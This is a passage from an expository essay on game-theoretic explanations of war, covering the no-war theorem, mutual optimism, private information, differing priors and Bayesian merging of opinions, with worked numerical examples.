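| 3 | −1/6 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1/6 | −2/3 | −1 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 0 |

If Alice thinks only about her own die, she will play with a 4, 5 or 6, because her expected winnings then exceed c. If Bob thinks the same way and both roll a 5, they play because of mutual optimism, since each puts their own chance of winning at 2/3 and of losing at only 1/6.

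But Alice should consider why Bob is willing to play. Even an unsophisticated Bob will refuse with less than a 4. Against a Bob who holds 4, 5 or 6, Alice can expect to lose with a 4, and with a 5 she breaks even but still has to pay c. She should therefore play only with a 6. (Fey and Ramsay eliminate the 4 and the 5 in separate steps, with the same result.) Bob can reason the same way, so he will also play only with a 6. Any game that both accept will then end in a tie, and each will have paid c for nothing. So both refuse to play even with a 6, although they cannot lose with it.

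### The no-war theorem

Fey and Ramsay then generalize from dice to countries. A state of the world now settles everything that affects the war, such as the quality of the troops and the plans of allies. In each state, country 1 would win with probability p1 and country 2 with probability p2, which add up to one. A negotiated settlement would give them shares r1 and r2, which also add up to one, and war would cost them c1 and c2, both positive. The settlement can vary with the state of the world in any way, so it can represent the outcome of any negotiation. Fey and Ramsay make the following assumptions:

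- The countries have a common prior.
- Each country's information forms a partition. It never rules out the truth, and it notices both what it has learned and what it has not.
- War is a public event, so both countries know it whenever it occurs.
- War occurs only if both countries stand firm. If either prefers to negotiate, both receive the settlement, on terms that do not depend on who asked for it.

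They prove that war then never occurs in equilibrium, where each country's strategy is a best response to the other's. Suppose war did occur, and let W be the set of states in which it does.

1. Either country could have had the settlement by choosing to negotiate. In every state in W, then, each country must expect its chance of winning, less its costs, to be at least as large as its share of the settlement.
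2. Because war is public, each country can always tell whether the true state is in W. So W consists of whole cells of country 1's partition and also of whole cells of country 2's.
3. What holds in every cell holds on average across W. The average of p1 is therefore at least the average of r1 plus the average of c1, and likewise for country 2.
4. Add the two inequalities together. Since p1 and p2 always add up to one, and so do r1 and r2, the sum is 1 ≥ 1 + the average total cost of war. War costs something, so this is impossible.

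Steps 2 and 3 repeat Aumann's averaging argument, with W in place of M. The argument assumes partitions because averaging fails if cells overlap. Suppose a third country is equally likely to join A, stay neutral or join B, and A wins only if the third country joins it. If the third country will join A, it sends A a telegram. Otherwise, A learns only that the third country has ruled out either neutrality or joining B, and fails to notice that no telegram has come. A therefore always thinks help may be coming and never puts its chance of winning below 1/2, although it wins in only one case out of three. B knows nothing and puts its own chance at 2/3. Their estimates add up to at least 1.17 despite the common prior, and neither side will see anything that corrects them.

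Fey and Ramsay construct a similar example in which both countries fight. But they also prove that many lapses of attention are harmless. If A didn't notice the telegram's absence but still considered all three courses possible, its estimate would fall to 1/3 and it would have no reason to fight. War becomes possible only when a leader's mistakes bias his beliefs rather than just making them vaguer.

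### Can one side impose peace?

Fey and Ramsay conclude that mutual optimism is not a valid explanation of war between rational states. But their proof covers any settlement, even one that gives almost everything to the weaker side, which the stronger side seems unlikely to accept. Slantchev and Tarar (2011) base their objection on this in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*.

Suppose A and B both know that each has an even chance of winning and that war would cost each of them 1/4 of the prize, so war is worth 1/4 to each. The settlement gives A 4/5 and B 1/5, so B would rather fight. Under Fey and Ramsay's rules, A can prevent war just by choosing to negotiate, which leaves B with 1/5. Neither state is uncertain about the odds or the costs, so the peace can't result from inferences like Alice's and Bob's. It results from A's ability to impose peace on an opponent that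 prefers war. In the online appendix to their article (2010), Slantchev and Tarar remark that if states had this ability, the United States could have won the second phase of the Iraq war by declining to fight the insurgents.

The appendix also contains a short proof that beliefs make no difference in a simple game that satisfies Fey and Ramsay's assumptions. Suppose A does not know whether B is content with the settlement or would rather fight. If B is content, A receives the settlement whether it stands firm or negotiates. If B would rather fight, standing firm brings war, which must be worse for A than the settlement because war leaves less to share and B expects to get more from it than from the settlement. A should therefore negotiate even if it thinks there is only one chance in a million that B wants to fight. Slantchev and Tarar argue that the game can't test whether optimism causes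 war, because A's optimism has no effect on what A does.

They attribute the problem to the economics that Fey and Ramsay drew on. Economists had proved that if two rational people share a prior, it cannot be common knowledge that both expect to gain by trading a risky asset. But anyone who declines a trade keeps what she has. Bob can refuse to play against Alice's 6 and lose nothing, whereas a weak state that refuses to fight a strong one may lose its territory anyway. Offers to trade are also more informative than threats of war. Nobody with a bad asset gains by pretending to want a trade she expects to lose on, but a weak state may well threaten war to try to win a concession, so its opponent cannot treat the threat as reliable evidence of strength.

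War becomes possible again when Slantchev and Tarar relax the assumptions. If neither side can impose peace and the terms are fixed, war occurs whenever B prefers it to those terms. War can also occur if A can still impose peace but does slightly better when B backs down. Suppose that the settlement is worth 0.8 to A, that war is worth 0.25, and that A gains an extra 0.05 if B backs down first. A will then stand firm as long as it thinks the chance that B will fight is less than 1/12. Even a minute gain is enough to overturn the theorem, as Slantchev and Tarar emphasize, but A will accept only a tiny risk of war for it. This result therefore weakens the theorem much less than their objection to the assumption that a side can impose peace.

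Fey and Ramsay wanted to know whether mutual optimism could cause a war by itself, so they needed a model in which nothing else could cause one. They therefore let either country impose peace, without claiming that real states can do so. If one country can start a war alone, it may do so when it is the only optimist, and Fey and Ramsay doubt that this counts as mutual optimism. They fixed the terms of settlement for a similar reason. If whoever asks for peace gets worse terms, both countries may stand firm to avoid conceding, and fight even though they agree completely about the odds.

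Slantchev and Tarar reply that this excludes the ways in which optimism leads to war. In the usual model of crisis bargaining, A makes a single offer and B either accepts it or fights. Suppose B wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, A thinks there is a 0.25 chance that B is strong, and each side loses 0.2 by fighting. A strong B will accept a share of 0.6, and a weak B will accept 0.2. If A offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If A offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 with probability 0.75 and otherwise fights a war with an expected payoff of zero, so it gets 0.6 on average. A rational A therefore makes the low offer, and war occurs whenever B is strong.

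Slantchev and Tarar call this a war caused by mutual optimism, because A was confident that B was weak and B knew that it was strong. But the two sides' estimates still left room for a deal. A put its chance of winning at 0.5 and B put its own at 0.8. These add up to 1.3, and no division would satisfy both sides only if the total reached 1.4. Given these estimates, any share for B between 0.6 and 0.7 would have suited both sides. A passed over those deals because it hoped B would accept a smaller share.

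A also regrets its gamble as soon as B refuses, because only a strong B would refuse, and A would now gladly offer 0.6. Fey and Ramsay conclude that A is no longer optimistic when the war begins and fights only because the rules of the game prevent a second offer. They argue that if the two sides had a hotline, one would call with a proposal that the other would accept.

Slantchev and Tarar have two answers. First, A may still be optimistic after a refusal if B can have more than two levels of strength. Suppose B's chance of winning is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, all equally likely, and war costs each side 0.1. If A treats each offer as its last, it first offers 0.15, which only the weakest B would accept. After a refusal it offers 0.4, although it now thinks there is an even chance that B will refuse again and fight. Second, if A could always use a hotline to prevent war, B would have no way to get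 a concession. In a version of the game with unlimited rounds, in which A can reopen talks after every refusal, they prove that A never concedes anything and B never gets to fight, even though B would prefer war to the terms of the peace.

Slantchev and Tarar call the mathematical logic of the no-war theorem "impeccable". The theorem shows that two rational states with a common prior cannot both knowingly prefer war to a settlement that either could get just by choosing it. This rules out the simplest story about mutual optimism, in which two confident governments can each see that the other wants to fight, and neither considers why. But Slantchev and Tarar are right that a state can't get peace just by choosing it. Private information can therefore still cause wars, because states gamble on how strong their opponents are and bluff about their own strength. This is close to what Fearon had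 argued. In these wars, at least one side is still learning what the other knows.

### When both sides know but neither can rely on it

Two sides may fight even when they agree exactly on who would win. In the earlier gun example, suppose that B's spy watches the trial without A ever finding out, and the gun fails. Both sides now know that A is weak, but A does not know that B knows. *What the Enemy Knows* (Chadefaux 2018) analyses bargaining in which one side is unsure what the other knows about its strength.

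Suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if its gun works and 0.3 if it does not, and war costs each side 0.1. Without a spy, B would think the gun 80 per cent likely to work, expect 0.2 from war, and so let A have 0.8 of the prize. If B knows the gun has failed, it expects 0.6 from war and will let A have only 0.4.

A knows that the gun has failed. It can demand 0.4 and be sure of getting it, or it can bluff by demanding 0.8, as it would with a working gun. The bluff gets A 0.8 if B doesn't know about the failure, but leads to a war worth 0.2 to A if B does. A does better by bluffing if it thinks the chance that B knows is less than two-thirds. If A bluffs and B knows, they go to war even though both put A's chance of winning at 0.3. Fey and Ramsay's theorem does not rule out this war, because B can start it without A's consent.

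B would like to warn A that it knows the truth. But an ignorant B would also benefit from claiming to know, if A believed it, so A has no reason to believe the claim. Chadefaux shows that letting B send messages that have no direct effect on payoffs leaves the probability of war unchanged. B could perhaps prove its claim by describing the trial in detail, but that would expose its spy.

More rounds of bargaining do not reliably prevent war either. A could start with a high demand and lower it each round until B accepted, but a B that knows A is weak will not wait indefinitely, because delay makes a deal worth less. In Chadefaux's example, a weak A would win with probability 0.4, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by a tenth. With these values, a B that knows A is weak will wait about three rounds at most. If B may hold any of four degrees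 of confidence that A is weak, A may not have enough rounds to try a demand suited to each, so some risk of war remains.

In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) call uncertainty about what the other side believes "misunderstanding". They treat it as a source of conflict, alongside uncertainty about an adversary's aims or strength and mistakes about what it has done. On this view, a mediator may need to do more than make sure both sides have the facts. In the case of the failed gun, both sides already knew the test result, but announcing it publicly would have prevented the war because A could no longer have hoped its bluff would work.

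### Where the proofs need a common prior

If both sides share a prior and reason correctly, full disclosure would prevent the wars above that come from private information. If A knew how strong B was, it would not make an offer that B was sure to reject, and if A knew about the spy, it would not bluff. Disclosure cannot prevent a war that comes from the rules of the bargaining, such as one where both sides stand firm because whoever asks for peace gets worse terms. With a common prior, rational sides can disagree about who would win only while something stays hidden. If two governments honestly and publicly state their estimates, keep updating on each other's statements and still differ, either one of them is reasoning badly or they did not start from the same prior. Aumann's theorem doesn't show which, and it gives no reason to expect governments to start from the same prior.

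The two staffs that watched the gun pass its trial from the same stand are in this position. If their priors of 0.8 and 0.1 are common knowledge, so are their posteriors of 0.9 and 0.2. Neither staff learns anything when the other announces its posterior, because each already knew the other's prior and saw the same trial. The kind of exchange that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied ends after one round, with the staffs as far apart as when it began. Aumann's proof fails here at its last step, because two different priors can give different probabilities for the same set of states.

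The no-war theorem fails in the same way, and Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that suitable pairs of different priors can produce war in their model. If both staffs accept, as before, that A wins with probability 0.9 with a working gun and 0.3 without one, A puts its chance of winning at 0.84 and B puts its own at 0.58. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, A expects 0.64 from war and B expects 0.38. If the settlement gives A 0.63 and B 0.37, both would rather fight, even though either could have the settlement just by asking for it. Slantchev and Tarar's objection does not apply here, because neither side wants to impose peace on the other. Different terms would not help if each side could refuse them, because the two sides together demand 1.02 of a prize worth 1.

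## What happens in a model of war when the priors differ?

The two staffs that watched the gun trial would both rather fight than accept any fixed division. But in that example, a war is a single fight that one side wins. Most wars consist of many battles, and each battle is evidence about the question that divides the two sides. *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam, 2004) models such a war. Its two nations start with openly different priors about who would win if they fought to the end, and they can bargain between battles.

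### A war fought battle by battle

The model treats war as a random walk in which each battle moves the front one step in one direction or the other. For example, A and B might each hold two forts in a row of four. The winner of each battle takes a fort from the loser. A wins the war when it holds all four forts and loses when it holds none, and the front may move back and forth for a long time before either happens.

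Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, describes the bargaining in a 2001 version of the model. One side makes an offer. If the other accepts, the war ends. If not, they fight a costly battle, which brings one of them closer to military victory. Both sides then update their beliefs based on the result, and bargaining resumes.

Luck in battle does not by itself cause fighting in such a model. Slantchev's *Markov Perfect Equilibrium in a Stochastic Bargaining Model* (2002) extends the 2001 version so that both sides can make offers and both prefer an early settlement to a late one. The two sides agree on A's chance of winning each battle. In the only equilibrium where their behaviour depends just on the military position, they settle without fighting. In Smith's 1998 model, sides that agreed on the odds could still prefer to fight, but they valued the forts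 for their own sake. If forts matter only as steps towards victory, the two sides need another reason to fight, such as different priors.

Suppose the two staffs now face a war over the four forts. After the trial, A puts the chance that the gun works at 0.9 and B puts it at 0.2. Both accept that A wins each battle with probability 2/3 if the gun works and 1/3 if it does not. Each side starts with two forts, so A must get two battles ahead to win the war. If the gun works, A wins the next two battles with probability 4/9 and loses both with probability 1/9. If they split the two battles, the war is back where it started. A's chance of winning the war with a working gun is therefore four times B's, or 0.8. With a faulty gun, A's chance is 0.2.

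Both staffs double their odds that the gun works each time A wins a battle and halve them each time A loses one. The table shows how one battle changes their beliefs.

| | A's belief that the gun works | B's belief that the gun works | A's chance of winning the war, according to A | B's chance of winning the war, according to B | Sum of the two chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.42 |
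| After A wins a battle | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 1.29 |
| After A loses a battle | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 1.33 |

If fighting to the end would reduce each side's payoff by 0.2, no fixed division satisfies both before the war, because their estimates add up to more than 1.4. After one battle, some divisions satisfy both sides whoever wins it, even if the rest of the war would still reduce each side's payoff by 0.2. These divisions give A between about 0.71 and 0.82 if A wins the battle, and between about 0.25 and 0.32 if A loses.

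Learning about the gun is only part of the reason. When A loses the battle, the gap between the staffs' beliefs about the gun grows slightly, from 0.70 to 0.71. They still move closer about the war because A has only one fort left, which makes their disagreement about the gun matter less. A working gun would now raise A's chance of winning from 0.07 to 0.53, a smaller difference than before the battle.

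These figures compare a deal with a fight to the finish, but a side that refuses an offer in the model commits itself only to one more battle. Let a be A's estimate of the chance that A wins the next battle, and b be B's estimate of the same chance. Suppose both expect to settle after the battle, with A receiving a share xW if it wins and xL if it loses, and that the battle costs each side d. No deal beforehand will satisfy both if

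**(a − b) × (xW − xL) > 2d**

This is the earlier condition for war, applied to a single battle. In the example, a is about 0.63 and b is 0.40. If A would get 0.75 after a victory and 0.30 after a defeat, the left-hand side is about 0.105, so the two sides will fight if the battle costs each of them less than about 0.05. Two sides whose disagreement is too small to justify a war to the finish may therefore still fight a battle if its costs are low enough.

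Slantchev reports that in the 2001 version, the two sides' expectations converge on stalemate and they then settle. Suppose there are many more forts, and each staff thinks A might win three battles in four, half of them, or one in four. A gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and B gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A therefore puts its chance of winning the next battle at 0.675, while B puts A's chance at 0.325. If they fight 20 battles and win 10 each, the estimates move to 0.57 and 0.43. After 40 battles, with 20 wins each, they are 0.51 and 0.49. The staffs now almost agree, though they started with opposite views and neither conceded anything to the other's reasoning.

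### What the model predicts

In Smith and Stam's model, later disputes between the same countries are less likely to turn violent after a long war than after a short one. The longer and more costly the previous war was, the shorter any later war is likely to be.

The example suggests that a war's length matters because two countries that have fought 40 battles begin their next dispute with closer expectations than two that have fought four. This is a deduction from a model. Even if historical evidence agrees with it, that may not show that the countries had different priors, because a long war can also reveal private information. A country that has fought its neighbour for five years knows a good deal about its neighbour's army, whatever it originally believed.

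Slantchev analyses a similar war in which the sides share a prior, but only one of them knows whether it is weak, moderately strong or very strong. When both sides are patient, he finds an equilibrium in which a weak side accepts the opponent's first offer. A moderately strong side refuses, fights a battle and then makes an offer that the opponent accepts. A very strong side fights two battles before settling. The war lasts at most two battles because each refusal shows that the side refusing is not weak. The war would last longer if there were more possible levels of strength or greater uncertainty about which level is the true one.

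Slantchev calls the players in Smith and Stam's 2001 version nonrational because they learn only from battles and ignore what their opponent's bargaining reveals. The criticism is right if B refuses an offer because of private information, since A should then try to infer it. But if A already knows B's prior, and B has no private information, A can predict the refusal and learns nothing from it, so it is not irrational for A to ignore it. Slantchev could still argue that A should doubt its own estimate because B disagrees, but that is the same dispute about common priors.

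If the sides in Slantchev's model pooled their information before the first battle, they would have nothing left to learn by fighting. The staffs in the example have already pooled theirs but could still need a battle before agreeing on terms.

### Are different priors an explanation?

In *The Common Priors Assumption* (2005; published as a comment in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2006), Fey and Ramsay criticise Smith and Stam for giving up the common prior. They accept that a theorist can consistently build a model with different priors, but object that such a model assumes what a theory of war should explain. A theorist who starts from a common prior must say what each side learned that drove their estimates apart, and what later brought them together. One who starts from different priors can skip explaining what drove the estimates apart. Fey and Ramsay compare this to explaining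 wars by saying that nations like to fight.

The comparison to a nation that enjoys war is too harsh, because such a nation would have no reason to stop when a battle changed its mind about the odds. Smith and Stam's nations do have one, and their model has implications for how long they will fight and whether they will fight again. But Fey and Ramsay are right that the model takes the original disagreement as given, so it cannot explain why one pair of countries disagrees about a new weapon while another pair agrees about the same weapon. Models of private information also take as given who learned what.

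Fey and Ramsay also argue that Smith and Stam didn't need different priors. Smith and Stam give the example of two countries that see a new weapon used in someone else's war and draw different conclusions about a war between themselves. Smith and Stam attribute the difference to the countries' views of how the world works. Fey and Ramsay reply that such views, or "theories", can be modelled as private information, with each country's education, advisers and military history determining which states of the world it can tell apart.

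They illustrate this with six states of the world, which both countries consider equally likely at the start. A would win a war against B only in states 1 and 2. The countries' observations of the distant war are consistent with states 1, 2, 5 and 6.

| True state | Would A beat B? | Consistent with the distant war? | States A considers possible | States B considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
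| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 2, 6 | 2, 5, 6 |
| 3 | No | No | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3 |
| 4 | No | No | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 5 | No | Yes | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 5, 6 |
| 6 | No | Yes | 2, 6 | 2, 5, 6 |

Suppose the true state is 2. Both countries know what happened in the distant war, because each has ruled out states 3 and 4. A is left with states 2 and 6 and wins in one of them, so it puts its chance of winning at 1/2. B is left with states 2, 5 and 6, and A wins in one of those three, so B puts A's chance at 1/3. They disagree even though they share a prior, reason correctly and know the same fact about the weapon.

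The two countries can also move further apart after learning another fact together. If both find out that the true state is not 6, A becomes certain that it will win, while B, which now thinks only states 2 and 5 are possible, puts A's chance at 1/2. The gap between their estimates grows from 1/6 to 1/2, which rules out a fixed division when war costs each side 0.2. In another of Fey and Ramsay's examples, both countries start with an estimate of 1/3, learn the same fact, and end with estimates of 1/3 and 1/2. So a theorist can explain why two governments react differently to the same news without assuming that their priors differ.

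### What happens if they compare notes?

Fey and Ramsay do not go on to let the two countries pool their information. In the original example, A can rule out state 5 and B cannot. If A tells B this, B is left with states 2 and 6, the same two as A, and both put A's chance at 1/2. A could instead announce only its estimate of 1/2, since B can work out that A would have announced 0 in state 5.

Pooling their information also removes the disagreement after they learn that the state is not 6. A knows that the true state is 2, so once B knows what A knows, both are certain that A would win. In the example where both start at 1/3, both would arrive at 1/2 if they pooled their information, before or after hearing the news. In each case, they disagree only because at least one of them doesn't know something the other knows.

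The examples therefore do not cover two staffs that have shared all their information and still disagree. They also differ from Smith and Stam's model, in which the nations know that their expectations differ. In the six-state example, the two sides' estimates are not common knowledge. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that the estimates would have to be equal if they were common knowledge.

Treating a theory as private information raises a further difficulty. In their model, a country never rules out the true state, so whatever it knows is true. A therefore cannot know that guns decide wars while B knows that they do not. At most, A may have seen evidence that favours guns and B evidence that favours trenches. Both sets of evidence can be genuine, and two countries with a common prior would reach a single estimate by combining them. This plausibly describes some military disagreements, but people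 who hold rival theories often disagree about what the combined evidence means. Mailath and Samuelson find that people who reason with different incomplete models often fail to reach common beliefs even after they interact.

In *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, Smith and Stam (2006) defend their approach as a useful way to study how rational actors with different beliefs might settle their disagreement through war. This is a reasonable defence of a model of how wars unfold and end, but it does not explain where the different beliefs came from, which is what Fey and Ramsay had asked.

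Smith and Stam could not have switched to a common prior and kept their results. A common prior can reproduce the disagreement in their example, but Fey and Ramsay themselves question whether any fighting would occur, because a common prior stops rational countries from knowingly taking opposite sides of a costly bet. This weakens Fey and Ramsay's claim that different priors are unnecessary.

### The step that needs a common prior

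The doubt about fighting rests on Fey and Ramsay's no-war theorem, whose proof averages each country's expectations over W, the set of states in which war occurs. Each country can calculate its averages with its own prior, so different priors do no harm until the final step, which adds the two countries' average chances of winning and requires that

**E1[p1 | W] + E2[p2 | W] = 1**

Here p1 and p2 are the two countries' chances of winning in a given state, and E1 and E2 are averages weighted by country 1's and country 2's priors. In every state, p1 and p2 add up to one, so their averages also add up to one if both countries use the same weights. The averages can add up to more than one if each country gives more weight to the states that favour it.

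In the war over the four forts, let A be country 1 and let W contain two states, one where the gun works and one where it does not. If both staffs gave a working gun the same probability q, A would put its chance of winning at 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), and B would put its own at 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q). These add up to one for any q. But A gives a working gun probability 0.9 and B gives it 0.2, so A puts its chance of winning at 0.74 and B puts its own at 0.68, which add up to 1.42. When the settlement is a fixed division, the proof no longer ends in a contradiction if the extra 0.42 is at least as large as the total cost of war. The theorem therefore still holds for some differences in priors.

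The final step also relies on the common prior to make the countries' expected shares of the settlement add up to one. Their actual shares do so in every state, but with different priors their expected shares may not if the terms vary with the state. Suppose the settlement gave A 0.8 of the prize if the gun works and 0.2 if it does not. A would then expect 0.74 from peace and B would expect 0.68. Each side would expect as much from the settlement as from war, without having to pay for the war, so neither would fight. Different priors defeat the proof here only because the division is fixed, so neither side gets a larger share if it is right about the gun.

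### Different priors as faulty reasoning

Fey and Ramsay report in the abstract of their 2007 article that their no-war result extends to countries with different priors. They also admit that some pairs of priors may produce war. These claims are compatible only because the result extends to some pairs and not to others.

Fey and Ramsay's argument uses an equivalence between models in which countries have different priors but process their information correctly and models in which they share a prior but process their information badly. They argue that any finite game of either kind has a counterpart of the other kind in which each player expects the same payoff from every action and therefore makes the same choices.

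The method for turning different priors into faulty reasoning uses two copies of every state, one for each player. For the two staffs after the gun trial, this gives four states.

| State | Shared prior | Does A consider it possible? | Does B consider it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun works, copy A | 0.45 | Yes | No |
| Gun does not work, copy A | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| Gun works, copy B | 0.10 | No | Yes |
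| Gun does not work, copy B | 0.40 | No | Yes |

A always assumes the true state is in copy A, so it puts the chance that the gun works at 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. B always assumes the true state is in copy B, so it gets 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2. These are the same estimates as before, but now both staffs have the same prior. If they considered all four states, both would put the chance at 0.55. They disagree because each has ruled out half the states without evidence.

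The no-war result still holds under some lapses of attention, such as failing to notice that a telegram has not arrived, but it requires that neither country ever rule out the true state. It also requires each country's mistakes to be nested, meaning that for any two states, the sets of possibilities the country would consider either do not overlap or one contains the other. The construction above breaks the first requirement in every state, because B has ruled out the true state if it is in copy A, and A has ruled it out if it is in copy B. Fey and Ramsay note that war can easily occur when a leader rules out the truth, for example because he cannot imagine the situation in which he is certain to lose.

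The extension therefore covers different priors only when they can be redescribed as a milder mistake. Suppose a third country has an even chance of joining A, and A wins only if it does. B believes that the third country always sends A a telegram if it is coming, but B cannot see whether one arrives. A believes that telegrams often get lost, and assigns a probability of 1/3 each to help with a telegram, help with a lost telegram, and no help. These priors differ, and if no telegram arrives, A will still put its chance of winning at 1/2, while B would say that A was certain to lose.

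Even so, they cannot both choose war under the theorem's assumptions. Each country must be able to tell when war will occur, and B cannot see the telegram, so war would have to occur whether or not a telegram comes. A would therefore have to be willing to fight without a telegram, when it puts its chance of winning at 1/2. B also puts its own chance at 1/2, so their estimates add up to one, and the cost of fighting makes at least one of them prefer the settlement. A's prior has the same effect here as the inattention of a leader who does not notice that the telegram is missing. No such harmless lapse has the same effect as the two staffs' priors about the gun, which can produce war in the game that the theorem describes. Fey and Ramsay do not list the priors that are equivalent to a harmless lapse, and refer readers to earlier technical work for the exact conditions.

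They call the choice between the two kinds of model largely a matter of taste, but they prefer models of faulty reasoning because faulty reasoning suggests how the disagreement arose, whereas different priors are there from the start. But the construction with two copies works for any pair of priors, however the two sides came by them. It shows only that a theorist can describe A's staff as ignoring half the possibilities, not that anyone on the staff has done so.

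The equivalence also applies only to the choices players make with the beliefs they have in a given game. It doesn't guarantee that they would respond to correction in the same way. If A's staff had overlooked copy B, a colleague could point out the omission, and if both staffs corrected their mistakes, they would agree on 0.55. A staff that merely starts from a different prior has no such omission to correct.

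## Do time and shared evidence remove the disagreement?

More evidence might bring two staffs' estimates closer even if the staffs differ only in their priors. After A's gun passed its trial, A's staff thought it 90 per cent likely to work and B's staff thought it 20 per cent likely. Suppose they had watched ten trials instead, and the gun had passed nine. Each pass multiplies both staffs' odds that the gun works by 2.25, and the one failure divides them by 6. A's staff ends up 99.9 per cent sure that the gun works, and B's staff 96.5 per cent sure. A's odds are still 36 times B's. But if a working gun raises A's chance of victory from 0.3 to 0.9, the remaining disagreement can prevent a deal only when the total cost of war is below about 2 per cent of the prize.

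### When opinions merge

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on their theorem, considers two people who start with different priors and observe the same stream of data forever. One assigns probabilities P to everything the stream might contain, and the other assigns probabilities Q. Their forecasts merge if the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero. If P gives zero probability only to things that also have zero probability under Q, then P dominates Q, and the forecasts merge with probability one under Q. If Q also dominates P, they merge with probability one under both P and Q.

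Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes people who meet the condition as rational and "not too opinionated". The condition matters because Bayes's rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Suppose B's staff had started out certain that the gun was faulty, while A's staff had its usual prior of 0.8. A's staff accepts that the gun could be faulty, so if it is, A's staff will eventually agree with B's. If the gun works, B's staff will never agree with A's, because it will attribute the passes to luck whether there are nine in ten tests or nine hundred in a thousand.

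The condition is easy to meet when there are only two hypotheses and a trial can only succeed or fail, but much harder when people can observe infinitely many different things. Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, cites a 1965 result by the statistician David Freedman that opinions then merge only in a set of cases that is negligible in a technical sense. Yildiz uses it to explain how two sides can live in the same world for decades and still have different priors when a dispute begins. Their general experience is too varied to bring their opinions together, although they may still learn to agree about something narrow, such as their bargaining power in one negotiation. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that theories of learning need substantive restrictions on what people believe, and that theorists should base these on evidence of how people behave, not on rationality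 alone.

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement can take. Suppose the side with the better guns wins two wars in three if guns decide wars, and one in three if they do not. B's staff is initially 10 per cent sure that guns decide wars. To become 90 per cent sure, it must see the better-armed side win seven more wars than it loses. Even if guns do decide wars, that will take 21 wars on average. With one comparable war every ten years, B's staff would need about two centuries, and the guns in use would change during that time.

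Wars also differ from one another. The theorem applies to people who have assigned a probability to everything they might observe, and a military staff that has never imagined aircraft cannot have assigned them even a small probability.

### Agreeing about every trial but not about the war

Weapon trials are much cheaper than wars, so a military staff can observe many of them. But a trial does not directly show who would win a war, and two staffs may disagree about what its results imply.

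Suppose A has another new weapon, and both sides give it a 1/2 chance of being decisive. They watch a trial together, and it succeeds. A thinks a trial succeeds with probability 0.9 if the weapon is decisive and 0.3 if it is not, so A's posterior is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. B thinks the trial had a 0.6 chance of succeeding either way, so B's posterior stays at 0.5.

The two sides' forecasts would not have revealed this disagreement beforehand, because both sides gave the weapon a 1/2 chance of being decisive and the trial a 0.6 chance of success. Their priors differed only in how they connected the weapon's performance in trials with its value in war.

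Sharing evidence can make such a disagreement dangerous. Suppose both sides accept that A would win with probability 0.9 if the weapon is decisive and 0.3 if it is not. Before the trials, both put A's chance of winning at 0.6, so they could have settled however cheap the war was. After a second successful trial, A is 90 per cent sure that the weapon is decisive and puts its chance of winning at 0.84. B still puts its own chance at 0.4. If war costs each side 0.1, no fixed division satisfies both, because their estimates add up to 1.24. (Two failed trials would have made A more pessimistic and left more room for a deal.)

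B could hardly keep expecting a 60 per cent success rate if 900 of the first 1,000 trials succeeded. But B might have been unsure of the success rate from the start and thought it had nothing to do with whether the weapon was decisive, perhaps because real battlefields are muddier than testing grounds. In that case, B will learn that trials succeed 90 per cent of the time and will agree with A about every future trial, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires, but it will still give the weapon only a 1/2 chance of being decisive.

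*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) builds on this gap between predicting the evidence and knowing what it means. Economists often defend the common prior assumption by saying that people with a long shared history will have learned to agree. The paper shows that they may still disagree, even when each person is only slightly unsure what the evidence means.

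Suppose A's prior that the weapon is decisive is 2/3 and B's is 1/3. A is almost sure that a decisive weapon passes about 90 per cent of trials and any other weapon about 10 per cent. B is almost sure that the figures are about 85 and 15 per cent. Each also allows a tiny chance that the trials are uninformative and every pass rate is equally likely. If the weapon passes 90 per cent of an endless series of trials, A becomes nearly certain that it is decisive. B did not expect that rate from either kind of weapon, so it concludes that the trials are uninformative and returns to 1/3. If the pass rate is 85 per cent, B becomes nearly certain that the weapon is decisive and A returns to 2/3. Whatever the rate, their final probabilities differ by at least about 1/3. Before the trials, each is nearly certain that it will learn whether the weapon is decisive and that the other will not.

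Without the tiny doubt, B would treat the 90 per cent as a lucky run by a weapon whose true rate was 85 per cent, however long the run lasted. Acemoglu and colleagues find this unreasonable. They give the example of a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Nuclear residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that the measurements were wrong.

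They prove that in any standard model of learning, some small doubt of this kind can produce lasting disagreement, though not every small doubt does. In one family of examples, whether the disagreement lasts depends on how quickly a person's probabilities fall as the pass rate moves away from the one she expects. The disagreement disappears if they fall as quickly as a bell curve, but it can last if they fall much more slowly.

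The result also concerns beliefs after infinitely many observations. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when the doubts are small enough, the two people's beliefs will be close for a long time before they separate. Two governments that watch fifty trials may never reach the point of separation, since fifty trials can barely distinguish a rate of 85 per cent from 90. Tiny doubts therefore do little to explain real disagreements about war. A plain difference over what a trial means, such as A's 0.9 and 0.3 against B's 0.6 either way, affects their beliefs from the first trial.

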